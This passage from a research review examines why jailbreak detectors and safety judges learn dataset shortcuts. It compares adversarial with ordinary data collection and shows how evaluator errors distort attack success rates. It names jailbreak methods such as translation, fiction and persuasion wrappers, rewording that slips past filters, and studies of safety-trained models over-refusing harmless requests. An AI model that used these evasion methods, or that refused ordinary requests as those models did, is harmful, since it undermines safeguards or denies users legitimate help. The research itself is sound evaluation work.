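The exact size of the AUC gap is less certain. AUC is undefined for a dataset with only one label, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets, which means that many of the comparisons are between scores from different classifiers. According to *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018), pooling of this kind can bias AUC downwards. Removing a wholly malicious dataset also reduces the malicious share of the remaining training data, which could lower the scores of the held-out prompts. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out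 cross-validation* (2024) describes this effect, but Fomin weighted the two classes equally in training, which should largely prevent it. The accuracy comparisons for individual datasets do not involve pooling, and most also show large drops.

A high AUC also does not guarantee a usable threshold. In Fomin's held-out tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for two datasets to 0.73 for another. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with MTK, a jailbreak detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. When its threshold was set to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of harmless instructions, MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of the harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat, depending on the model, so the curated prompts were a poor stand-in for harmless prompts in ordinary use.

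Other researchers have also begun to hold out whole datasets. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, describes an evaluation that does this to check whether a threshold chosen on some datasets works on a held-out one.

### How much the name of the dataset gives away

A classifier can use a dataset's identity only if it can recognise the dataset. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Accuracy was 89.1% on the raw activations, which the main safety classifier used.

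A prompt's dataset strongly predicts its label in this benchmark, and for the 11 datasets with only one label, it determines the label. Fomin's published counts imply that guessing the more common label in each prompt's dataset would be right for about 90% of all 105,000 prompts. Scoring each prompt by the malicious share of its dataset would give an AUC of about 0.97. A classifier could therefore come close to the AUC of 0.996 without learning what makes a prompt malicious, and cross-validation would not reveal this.

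This calculation shows how much a classifier could gain from the shortcut, but it doesn't show what Fomin's classifiers did. They still ranked 91% of pairs correctly on held-out datasets, where they could not have inferred the label directly from the dataset's identity, so they had clearly learned something that transferred.

### Whether dataset identity causes the gap

Fomin looked for shortcuts by checking how much the classifier's weight on each feature changed when a dataset was left out of training. If *w* is a feature's weight after training on all datasets, and *w*₋ᵢ is its weight after training without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is the smallest value of *w*₋ᵢ/*w* over all datasets. A retention near 1 means no single dataset was responsible for the weight. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5.

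By this rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama 3.1 8B were shortcuts, as were 22 of 50 in Gemma 3 27B. For Llama, the share ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcut features were strongly associated with malicious prompts overall, so a simple check of how often each feature occurs in each class would have missed them. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

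But removing all 14 features barely changed the held-out result. Average AUC on the mixed datasets fell from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. None of seven attempted fixes closed the gap.

A competing explanation is that the held-out datasets contain new kinds of attack. If so, accuracy should fall much further when every dataset of one kind is held out at once than when they are held out one at a time. When Fomin tried this, overall accuracy fell by only another 2.6 points, which suggests that much of the original loss came from peculiarities of individual datasets. For direct harmful requests, however, accuracy fell from 71% to 45% when both AdvBench and HarmBench were held out, so a lack of similar attacks matters in some cases.

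Some evidence also suggests that a dataset's identity is hard to separate from real signs of harm. Fomin found that the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best distinguished the datasets accounted for 9.2% of the length of the safety classifier's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random directions. This is consistent with the classifier relying partly on dataset identity, but it would also occur if some datasets had more harmful prompts than others, which they do.

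### Similar patterns in models trained to refuse

Developers also train chatbots on harmful prompts paired with refusals. These chatbots can learn the wording of the prompts much as guard models can, and their mistakes are easier to see because they refuse openly.

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao et al., 2025) studied LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, after safety training on a dataset called VLGuard. More than 80% of VLGuard's safe queries begin with "What", while only unsafe queries begin with "Share". After training, one version of the model refused 4.5% of harmless queries. When the researchers reworded the same queries to begin with "Share", it refused 91.8%. The original model had refused 0.4% with either wording, so safety training must have created the difference. Hiding the word "Share" from the trained model also made a refusal less likely. Rewording could also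 get harmful queries past the model.

Chen and colleagues had more success with machine unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge from a model without training it on example refusals. The better of their two methods reduced refusals of the "Share" queries to 7.6%. The resulting model seldom refused harmful queries either, but gave irrelevant answers to 94% of them.

Models can treat a question's position in a prompt as a sign of harm, just as they can an opening word. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 and Mistral models trained to resist prompt injection with StruQ or SecAlign. They put two harmless exam questions in each prompt. Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, when they came first and 90% when they came second. Without the defence, it refused 0.5% and 4%.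 Mistral with SecAlign refused 1% when they came first and 90% when they came second. Injected instructions usually come after legitimate ones, so the training is meant to make models somewhat suspicious of later instructions, but these models applied that suspicion to ordinary questions.

Li and colleagues also report that removing words typical of attacks reduced false alarms in separate prompt-injection detectors. Their third claim, that the defences generalise poorly to new topics, has weaker support. They measured a fall in accuracy on reasoning benchmarks but did not vary the topic while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

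Learned refusals can also spread to harmless requests with similar wording. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove only the harm from the harmful prompts used to train a model. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet, for example, became one about opening it legally. Before safety training, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training in which harmless examples carried 80% of the weight, it refused 71.4%. The researchers then reworded the requests in three steps, each further from the original. The refusal rate fell to 70.6%, 64.3% and then 45.4%, when the request was only about obtaining documents safely from an office.

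## Adversarial and ordinary data collection compared

Red-team datasets differ from ordinary use in several ways at once, so we cannot tell from the shortcuts classifiers learn how much damage comes from the attacking itself. Measuring that requires two datasets that differ mainly in whether the people writing the examples were trying to beat a model. Researchers at Facebook took part in four such experiments between 2019 and 2021, one on offensive language. The experiments used small language models such as BERT, which are far weaker than current guard models, but they controlled the amount of data and the instructions to workers much more closely than any comparison of finished products can.

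### Trying to fool a model, and succeeding

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups that wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. One group earned a bonus for each question that the BERT model answered wrongly, and a second for each question that the ELECTRA model answered wrongly. The third group had no model to beat. All the groups saw the same passages and received the same base pay.

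From the BERT experiment, the researchers made three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT, the second was a random sample of all the questions the same workers wrote, whether or not they fooled BERT, and the third contained ordinary questions. The researchers trained several models on each set, then tested them on three adversarial test sets from earlier work and on 12 other datasets. The table shows the share of answers that RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, got exactly right, averaged from the published scores. It lists DROP, one of the 12 datasets, separately because DROP was also collected adversarially.

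| Training questions | Three adversarial test sets | DROP | 11 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 32.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |
| Sample of all attempts to fool BERT | 33.5% | 38.1% | 43.0% |
| Ordinary questions | 24.3% | 24.4% | 45.7% |

Training on adversarial questions made RoBERTa better at adversarial tests and worse at most others. The loss was larger for BERT, which did significantly better on nine of the 12 datasets when trained on ordinary questions.

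But most of the loss came from discarding failed attempts to fool the model. Training on a sample of all attempts kept the whole gain on adversarial tests and lowered RoBERTa's scores on other tests by less than three points, while training only on successful attempts lowered them by more than seven. BERT and ELECTRA showed a similar pattern. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the attempt to fool a model matters more than success. That conclusion fits the gains on adversarial tests but not the losses on the others.

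A change in the kinds of question probably explains part of this. BERT seems to have been good at questions about dates, so workers learned to avoid them, and filtering removed many of the rest. Among 1,130 held-out questions of each kind, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 103 from the sample of all attempts and 50 of those that fooled BERT. Training on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gives a model few examples of a common kind of question. Some builders of safety datasets filter in a similar way. One, interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, kept only prompts whose replies Llama Guard had labelled harmful.

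Adding ordinary data reduced but did not eliminate RoBERTa's deficit on the 11 other test sets. When the researchers combined each training set with 23,100 existing questions, the deficit halved to just over one point for the model trained on the sample of all attempts, but was still about six points for the model trained on questions that had fooled BERT.

Adversarial collection did better in a later randomised experiment. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) trained ELECTRA on either 2,000 adversarial questions or 2,000 ordinary ones. On the same collection of outside datasets, the model's average F1 (here a measure of word overlap between two answers) was 58.8 with the adversarial questions and 52.0 with the ordinary ones. Workers earned a bonus for fooling the model but could also submit questions that failed to, and only 1.9% of their questions were valid and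 fooled it. The adversarial set therefore resembled Kaushik and colleagues' sample of all attempts more than their filtered set. This may be why it did no harm, though it does not explain why it helped so much.

### Offensive messages

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment closest to safety evaluation. The researchers began with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked workers to write offensive messages that the classifier would label safe, then retrained it on the successful ones and repeated the process. In the second and third rounds, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. Each round produced 1,000 messages. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without having to fool a classifier.

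Both datasets then received nine safe messages for every offensive one, taken from friendly small talk between strangers, so they differed only in their offensive messages. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary offensive messages and in 1.2% to 2.6% of those from the adversarial rounds, where workers relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

The table compares the classifiers after all three rounds. The researchers had also trained both on the Wikipedia comments.

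| Test set | Offensive messages in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial messages | Ordinary | 76.8% | 28.7% | 41.8 |
| Adversarial messages | Adversarial | 70.4% | 65.0% | 67.6 |
| Ordinary messages | Ordinary | 90.8% | 85.3% | 88.0 |
| Ordinary messages | Adversarial | 77.0% | 91.7% | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | Ordinary | 82.2% | 82.0% | 82.1 |
| Wikipedia comments | Adversarial | 71.4% | 86.1% | 78.0 |

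Adversarial training raised recall on all three test sets, but it also raised false alarms. The published scores imply that the classifier trained on ordinary messages wrongly flagged about 26 of the 2,700 safe messages (1.0%), while the one trained on adversarial messages wrongly flagged about 82 (3.0%). On Wikipedia comments, false alarms nearly doubled.

One likely reason is that workers wrote offensive messages that looked harmless, but nobody wrote harmless messages that looked offensive. The training data therefore gained many bland messages that were offensive and few that were harmless. Red-teaming is usually one-sided in the same way. However, the researchers also set each classifier's threshold using validation data of the same kind as its training data, and catching subtle messages may simply have required a lower threshold. Comparing the classifiers at equal recall would help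 separate these explanations.

The gain in robustness was large and extended beyond a fixed test set. In the third round, the classifier trained on two rounds of attacks flagged 81% of the new messages workers tried, while the original classifier flagged 17%. Workers' average score for getting messages past the classifiers fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. It rose to 2.89 when workers could reply to a conversation, because a harmless sentence can be offensive as an answer to a particular remark. Nobody attacked the classifier trained on ordinary messages, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement would have come from extra data of any kind.

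### Twenty rounds of attacks

Three rounds may be too few to judge the method. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 20 rounds. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether a passage implies a given statement. The researchers used only ten passages so that a model could improve quickly from one round to the next. Some workers wrote statements without a model to fool, some tried to fool a model that never changed, and some tried to fool one the researchers retrained after every round.

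The main test set contained 979 statements that experts had written without a model, and people scored 93.2% on it. The model trained on ordinary statements was ahead for the first four rounds and then levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against an updated opponent reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. The model trained on attacks against an unchanging opponent scored between the two.

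The adversarial statements were more varied, had longer and more complex sentences, and contained fewer shortcuts. A classifier that saw only the statement, and not the passage it was supposed to follow from, should do little better than always guessing the more common label, but it was right 75.4% of the time on ordinary data and 69.7% on data from the updated opponent. Ordinary collection evidently produces shortcuts too, because people who only have to write an acceptable example tend to repeat themselves.

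This result is good evidence for adversarial collection, but it contradicts Kaushik and colleagues less than it first appears to. The expert test used the same ten passages as the training data, and all three methods gave about the same accuracy on two outside test sets. Wallace and colleagues also kept failed attempts if other workers agreed on the labels, and they let workers attack with statements of either label. A safety dataset built the same way would contain both harmless requests that a guard model had wrongly flagged and harmful ones it had missed. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, although the researchers still consider the adversarial examples better value.

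### Abuse found by searching

Researchers can also fill a dataset with harmful cases without asking anyone to attack a model. Since most posts on social media are harmless, builders of abusive-language datasets often search for words or topics that tend to accompany abuse. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) calls this focused sampling. It reports that classifiers scored much lower on popular datasets under realistic conditions that reduced sampling bias. The bias was most noticeable in datasets built by focused sampling, and it had more effect where a larger share of the abuse was implicit, without slurs or other obvious signs.

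Focused sampling can tie a harmless topic to the abuse label. If a search for abuse returns many hostile posts about a television programme, and the harmless posts come from elsewhere, the programme's name predicts abuse. *Ruddit* (2021), which introduces a dataset of Reddit comments, describes topic and author biases of this kind in a well-known Twitter dataset whose builders had searched for terms common in offensive tweets. A classifier trained on such data can score well by recognising the topic or the author, but it will fail on other people's posts about the same topic.

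Some of the damage can be avoided. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), on misleading keywords in abuse detection, recommends drawing a random sample first and then applying criteria that raise the share of abuse, since this produces less biased data than using the criteria to draw the sample. It also defends searching for slurs in some cases, provided the dataset includes enough implicit abuse. However, the datasets that Wiegand and colleagues examined came from different sources, so differences in the underlying text could explain some of the apparent effect of sampling.

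### Difficulty, share and variety

These studies changed how difficult the examples were, what share of them were harmful, and how varied they were. The term "adversarial data" tends to cover all three without distinguishing them.

| Study | Difficulty | Share of harmful cases | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues | Higher in adversarial data | Does not apply | Fewer questions about dates and people |
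| Dinan and colleagues | Higher in adversarial data | 10% in both datasets | Less profanity, more negation and figures of speech |
| Wallace and colleagues | Higher in adversarial data | Does not apply; labels roughly balanced | Wider vocabulary and less repetition |
| Wiegand and colleagues | Not controlled | Raised by focused sampling | Tied to particular topics and authors |

Variety in the data explains the losses better than difficulty alone. In the first three studies in the table, the adversarial examples were harder than the ordinary ones, yet results on the main non-adversarial tests got worse in two and better in the third. Adversarial collection helped most where it broadened the data, and hurt most where filtering had removed common kinds of example. This reading is reasonable but not established, because there are few experiments and each used different tasks.

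None of the experiments varied the share of harmful cases while keeping the other two factors fixed. They also included plenty of ordinary or balanced data, whereas a pure red-team dataset has no benign prompts. The losses in these experiments, a few points of accuracy or two extra false alarms per hundred safe messages, are therefore a poor guide to the effects of training on attacks alone, which could be much worse.

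The case for adversarial data in safety is still strong. Random sampling would hardly find some rare harms, and ordinary workers asked for offensive text often supply obvious examples that a list of swear words would catch. People also try to defeat guard models, which they rarely do with question-answering systems. Losing three points of accuracy on ordinary questions to gain nine on adversarial ones would be a bad tradeoff for a search engine, but it might be a good one for a filter against weapons instructions. The experiments support keeping the attacks, including the failed ones, and adding the kinds of examples the attackers left out.

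### Specialised guard models and general models

Since 2021, general language models have become good enough to classify harm without being specially trained to do so. Comparing them with specialised guard models gives a rougher test of what specialised training does, because the two groups differ in size and design as well as data, and because general models have also had safety training on harmful prompts.

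General models did better than specialised detectors in the first large comparison. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark that contains plain harmful prompts and the same kinds of request inside jailbreaks. GPT-4, told only to answer 0 for benign or 1 for harmful, caught about 87% of each and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. LLM Guard, a specialised product, caught 79.9% of the jailbreaks but only 0.2% of the plain requests. Meta's Prompt Guard caught 54.5% of the jailbreaks and 4.9% of the plain requests. The researchers' blog post of the same name adds that specialised systems would flag a jailbreak template even when it asked for a hot chocolate recipe.

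We would expect this result from a classifier that had learned to recognize the form of an attack but not its harm. But LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are meant to detect jailbreaks and similar attacks, so their makers would not expect them to catch every plain question about bombs. Llama Guard 4 is a fairer example because Meta built it to moderate content. It caught about 63% of plain harmful prompts, while the six general models caught between 76% and 87%. GPT-4 helped label the prompts, which may have given it a small advantage.

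Later that year, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever written policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares it with gpt-oss, the general model OpenAI built it from. On an internal test that counts a text as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy, the larger version scored 46.3% and its general counterpart 32.5%. The gap was smaller on ToxicChat, with F1 scores of 79.3 and 76.7. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Specialised training evidently helped, but OpenAI does not say where its training examples came from, so the comparison is not evidence for training on attacks in particular.

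*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to BELLS, tested 33 systems from 17 developers and largely reversed the earlier finding on plain requests. On harmful prompts without jailbreaks, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, 94.9%, with no false alarms when it counted "controversial" as harmful. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, had a recall of 93.5%, which was not significantly different. Results for replies were just as close. The 2025 result therefore reflected the products then on the market more than any fixed limit on specialised models.

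However, these scores do not rule out a bias against harmless engagement. In BELLS-O's test of replies, the prompt and reply are always either both harmful or both harmless, so an evaluator could get a perfect score by judging only the prompt. The benchmark also leaves out borderline content, where shortcuts are most likely to matter.

When Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests inside jailbreaks, specialised detectors still had a higher median false positive rate (50.4%) than general models (14.2%). Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless ones. The researchers attribute these errors to specialised detectors responding to adversarial form instead of harmful intent. This explanation fits a training set in which unusual formatting nearly always came with an attack.

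Part of this gap is a matter of definition. A company might want to block any jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless, and a detector built for that purpose is correct to flag a jailbreak about hot chocolate. The harmless examples also have limited variety, because one of the four jailbreak datasets wraps a single harmless sentence in hundreds of different ways.

Newer general models in the same family usually raised fewer false alarms, without necessarily catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of harmless jailbreaks, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while recall hardly changed. Specialised detectors were clearly better at detecting prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, while no general model caught more than 69.2% of injections. But the general models were prompted to look for harm, not injected instructions,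 so a better prompt might narrow the difference.

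## What the skew does to measured safety

Researchers usually summarise an evaluator's labels as an attack success rate. An evaluator that treats engagement as a sign of harm, or refusal wording as a sign of safety, distorts this rate by an amount that depends on how the tested model tends to reply.

### From error rates to a reported rate

Let *a* be the true attack success rate, the share of replies that really are harmful. For an evaluator with recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, correct flags make up *ra* of all replies and false alarms make up *f*(1 − *a*), so

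reported rate = *ra* + *f*(1 − *a*).

In a hypothetical example, a model gives harmful replies to 5% of attacks, and the evaluator flags 95% of harmful replies and 20% of harmless ones. Correct flags contribute 4.75 percentage points to the reported harm rate and false alarms 19, so the reported rate is 23.75%, nearly five times the true rate.

The developer then trains a new model to give safe partial answers where the old one refused, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The new model gives harmful replies to only 2.5% of attacks. Suppose the evaluator never flags a harmless refusal but flags 40% of harmless replies that engage with the attack. Half of the old model's harmless replies engaged, which is why the false positive rate was 20%. Three quarters of the new model's harmless replies engage, so the rate is now 30%. The reported attack success rate is

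0.95 × 2.5% + 0.30 × 97.5% = 31.6%.

The new model does half as much harm but scores a third worse, although the evaluator has not changed. If the share of harmless replies that engage had risen only from 50% to 55%, the false positive rate would have been 22%, enough to hide the whole improvement.

The problem also gets worse as models get safer. When *a* is close to zero, the reported rate is close to *f*, so further safety work can't lower it unless that work also changes how the model words its harmless replies or makes the model refuse more often.

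### Correcting the reported rate

If the error rates are known, solving the formula for *a* recovers the true rate:

*a* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Saerens and colleagues' standard way of estimating a base rate is the same calculation. The correction requires *r* to be greater than *f*, meaning the evaluator does better than chance. For the old model, it gives the correct rate of (23.75 − 20)/(95 − 20), or 5%.

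*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language-model judges. It estimates the two error rates from a sample of answers that people have also labelled, and derives a confidence interval that accounts for the sample's limited size. The interval can be wide. If the developer in the example had measured the false positive rate on 200 harmless replies, the paper's variance formula would give an estimate of 5% plus or minus 7 percentage points, even with unlimited test replies and a perfectly known recall. Narrowing that to plus or minus one point would take about 10,000 labelled harmless replies.

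More labels would not help with the new model if they all came from the old model's outputs. With the old model's error rates, the correction gives (31.6 − 20)/(95 − 20), or 15.5%, and the developer would conclude that harm had tripled when it had halved. With the new model's false positive rate of 30%, the correction gives (31.6 − 30)/(95 − 30), or 2.5%, which is correct.

Reusing error rates is valid only if the evaluator's verdict depends solely on whether the reply is harmful. An evaluator that treats engagement as a sign of harm doesn't meet this condition, because it is more likely to flag a harmless reply when the model engaged.

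Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which the correction made things worse. The judges graded answers to exam questions as correct or incorrect, so the study isn't about harm, but the algebra is the same. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

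The judge was much worse at grading Gemma. It passed Qwen's correct answers 38 percentage points more often than Qwen's wrong ones, but Gemma's only 9 points more often. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, an estimator that relies more directly on the human labels for each model, got the direction right but overestimated the gap at 14.9 points. Biology was the worse of the two subjects Fiedler examines in detail. In mathematics, where the models were almost tied, the shared correction still produced a false difference of 6 to 9 points.

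### Three success rates for the same attacks

Real evaluators can disagree far more than those in the example. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight types of attack on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, and graded the results in three ways.

- A keyword check counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases. This is close to the rule "engaged means harmful" in its pure form.
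- A classifier that Huang, Gupta and colleagues released in 2023 gave each reply a risk score. It had learned from pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other, considering both helpfulness and harmlessness.
- A general model, Qwen3 30B, followed a rubric from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The rubric asks whether the reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

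| Type of attack | Keyword check | Preference-trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a language with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight types | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attack types according to the keyword check and the classifier, and the least successful according to the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the final replies from one of the models, Vicuna. In 31 of 50, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase and no harmful information, yet the classifier counted 80% of the translation attacks on Vicuna as successes.

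The classifier's training data may explain this. People can reject a reply because it is harmful, unhelpful or incoherent. A classifier trained on these choices could give a clumsy translation a high risk score just for being a bad reply. It could also pass a fluent story that contains harmful instructions, which would account for the zero. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The classifier's zero for the fictional-story attack is still useful evidence, because that attack produced only one reply per request and the evaluators had nothing to choose between. Translation attacks had four attempts per request, and the evaluators chose among them in different ways, which could account for some of the disagreement. If the rubric's verdicts are right, the classifier missed all 56 successful story attacks and wrongly counted at least 90 failed translation attacks as successes,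 so no single pair of false-negative and false-positive rates could correct both results.

Even the keyword check's false positive rate varies with the type of attack. If we again assume that the rubric is right, and that the keyword check caught every success the rubric found, then the check wrongly counted 140 of 146 failed translation attacks (96%) as successes, but only 43 of 94 failed story attacks (46%).

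The rubric's figures may be inaccurate, because nobody checked this version of the rubric judge against human labels, and the judge, Qwen3 30B, also wrote the persuasion prompts whose results it later graded. It counted every persuasion attack on Vicuna as a success, while the classifier counted 18%. But a weak judge is unlikely to explain the result for translation, since reading the replies by hand supports the rubric.

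Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times, with no attack. The keyword check counted at least one success for every request. The classifier did so for 80% of requests and the rubric for 50%, while an informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Repetition magnifies a small false positive rate because one false alarm is enough to count the request as a success. If an evaluator has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless reply, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 such replies is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%.

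### Grading the content of the answer

The rubric avoids giving credit for engagement alone. For each reply, the StrongREJECT score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5, and these ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before they enter the formula. A refusal scores zero, and so does a reply that engages but offers nothing specific or convincing. The judge is instructed to disregard most disclaimers, which should reduce the effect of apologetic wording.

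Souly and colleagues compared this evaluator and seven existing ones with human ratings of 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. The table shows each evaluator's average error, and how well its ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking (1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse).

| Evaluator | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Check for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
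| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric version | +0.012 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned version | −0.023 | 0.900 |

The check for refusal phrases tended to rank the attacks backwards. Two further experiments suggest why. Souly and colleagues used 37 attack methods to modify harmful requests, then sent the modified requests to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered without an attack. The methods that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same methods lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. An attack that is good at preventing refusals therefore tends to produce more answers that are useless, and an evaluator that looks only for refusals counts these as successes.

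OpenAI's moderation classifier erred in the other direction, giving very low scores to replies that people had rated harmful. It detects offensive content, but dangerous instructions can be politely worded.

The StrongREJECT formula does not measure whether the content is harmful, because it rests on the assumption that every prompt is a request no model should fulfil. A detailed and convincing answer to an ordinary question would therefore get close to full marks. A careful partial answer to a risky question is also specific and convincing, so its score depends on whether the judge counts it as helping with the forbidden part of the request. The rubric is well designed to reject empty answers, but Souly and colleagues did not test it separately on careful ones.

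*JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) breaks the judgment into smaller parts. A language model divides the harmful request into at most five sub-questions and gives them weights that add up to 1. It then discards irrelevant sentences from the reply, matches the rest to the sub-questions and scores each sub-answer from 0 to 1. The overall score is the weighted sum, and anything above 0.25 counts as a successful attack.

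In one example, a model asked for a weapon lists baking ingredients and gives vague instructions for putting them together. The sub-question about materials (weight 0.35) scores 0, the one about assembly (weight 0.45) scores 0.25, and the one about setting off the weapon (weight 0.20) scores 0. The weighted total is 0.1125, so the attack counts as failed, although the model never refused.

Chu and colleagues used JADES to regrade an attack that forces the model to follow a fixed answer template, then compared the results with those of the standard evaluator from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark. The last column assumes that JADES's grades are correct and that the standard evaluator also counted every success JADES found.

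| Model | Standard evaluator | JADES | Implied false positive rate of the standard evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 90% | 49% | 80% |
| Vicuna | 89% | 57% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93% | 69% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 72% | 21% |

GPT-4 went from the safest of the four models to the least safe. Chu and colleagues attribute this to ability, because a successful attack on a strong model usually produces a coherent and fairly complete answer, while weaker models often produce something that only looks like an answer. The reversal is similar to the one in the invented example but has a different cause. The standard evaluator here is a prompted judge, not a classifier trained on attacks, and the replies it misjudged seem to have been mostly empty or wrong rather than careful and harmless.

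The new ranking also depends on the cut-off. If only scores of 0.75 or more count as success, the rates fall to between 6% and 14%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo becomes the least safe.

### Six evaluators on the same replies

The developers of an evaluator usually test it themselves, with their own data and judge model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six evaluators more independently: JADES, StrongREJECT, HarmBench's classifier, the JailbreakBench judge, JailbreakRadar, and JailMeter. All except HarmBench's classifier used the same judge model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with its safeguards removed so that it would not refuse to grade harmful text.

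JADES agreed best with human labels on both test sets (92.3% and 95.2% accuracy), followed by StrongREJECT (89.5% and 93.0%) and HarmBench's classifier. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse. HarmBench's result suggests that training a classifier for this task does not necessarily make it unreliable.

One of the test sets, JailbreakQR, comes from the developers of JADES, which might have given JADES an advantage. But JADES also led on the other, JailMeter-Eva, which comes from the developers of JailMeter. Chu and colleagues count 255 of JailbreakQR's 400 replies as at least partly successful attacks, but Mu's published scores imply at most 223. The two papers may have used different versions of the labels, so Mu's 92.3% is not directly comparable with the 98.5% that Chu and colleagues report for JADES.

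JailMeter-Eva is the more relevant set because it contains no refusals. Of its 330 replies, people judged 73 to be successful attacks, a true rate of 22.1%. Mu's scores imply that the JailbreakBench judge flagged 30 of the 257 unsuccessful replies and missed 18 successful ones. JADES flagged 10 and missed 6. The two judges would report success rates of 25.8% and 23.3%, both close to the true rate because false alarms and misses partly cancelled out.

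The evaluators' errors would not cancel out for a safer model. If only 1% of its engaged replies were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the JailbreakBench judge would label 12.3% harmful. JADES, the best of the six evaluators, would label 4.8% harmful, nearly five times the true rate. An attack success rate of a few per cent is therefore hard to distinguish from zero without human checks, unless most of the harmless replies are plain refusals.

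### Harmful answers labelled as evasion

Asking a judge to separate engagement from harm can also produce rates that are much too low. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) combined 100 harmful requests with nine types of attack and gave the resulting 900 prompts to Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Eight judges labelled every reply as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The instructions defined an evasion as a reply that deflects into fiction, general education or disclaimers without giving harmful detail.

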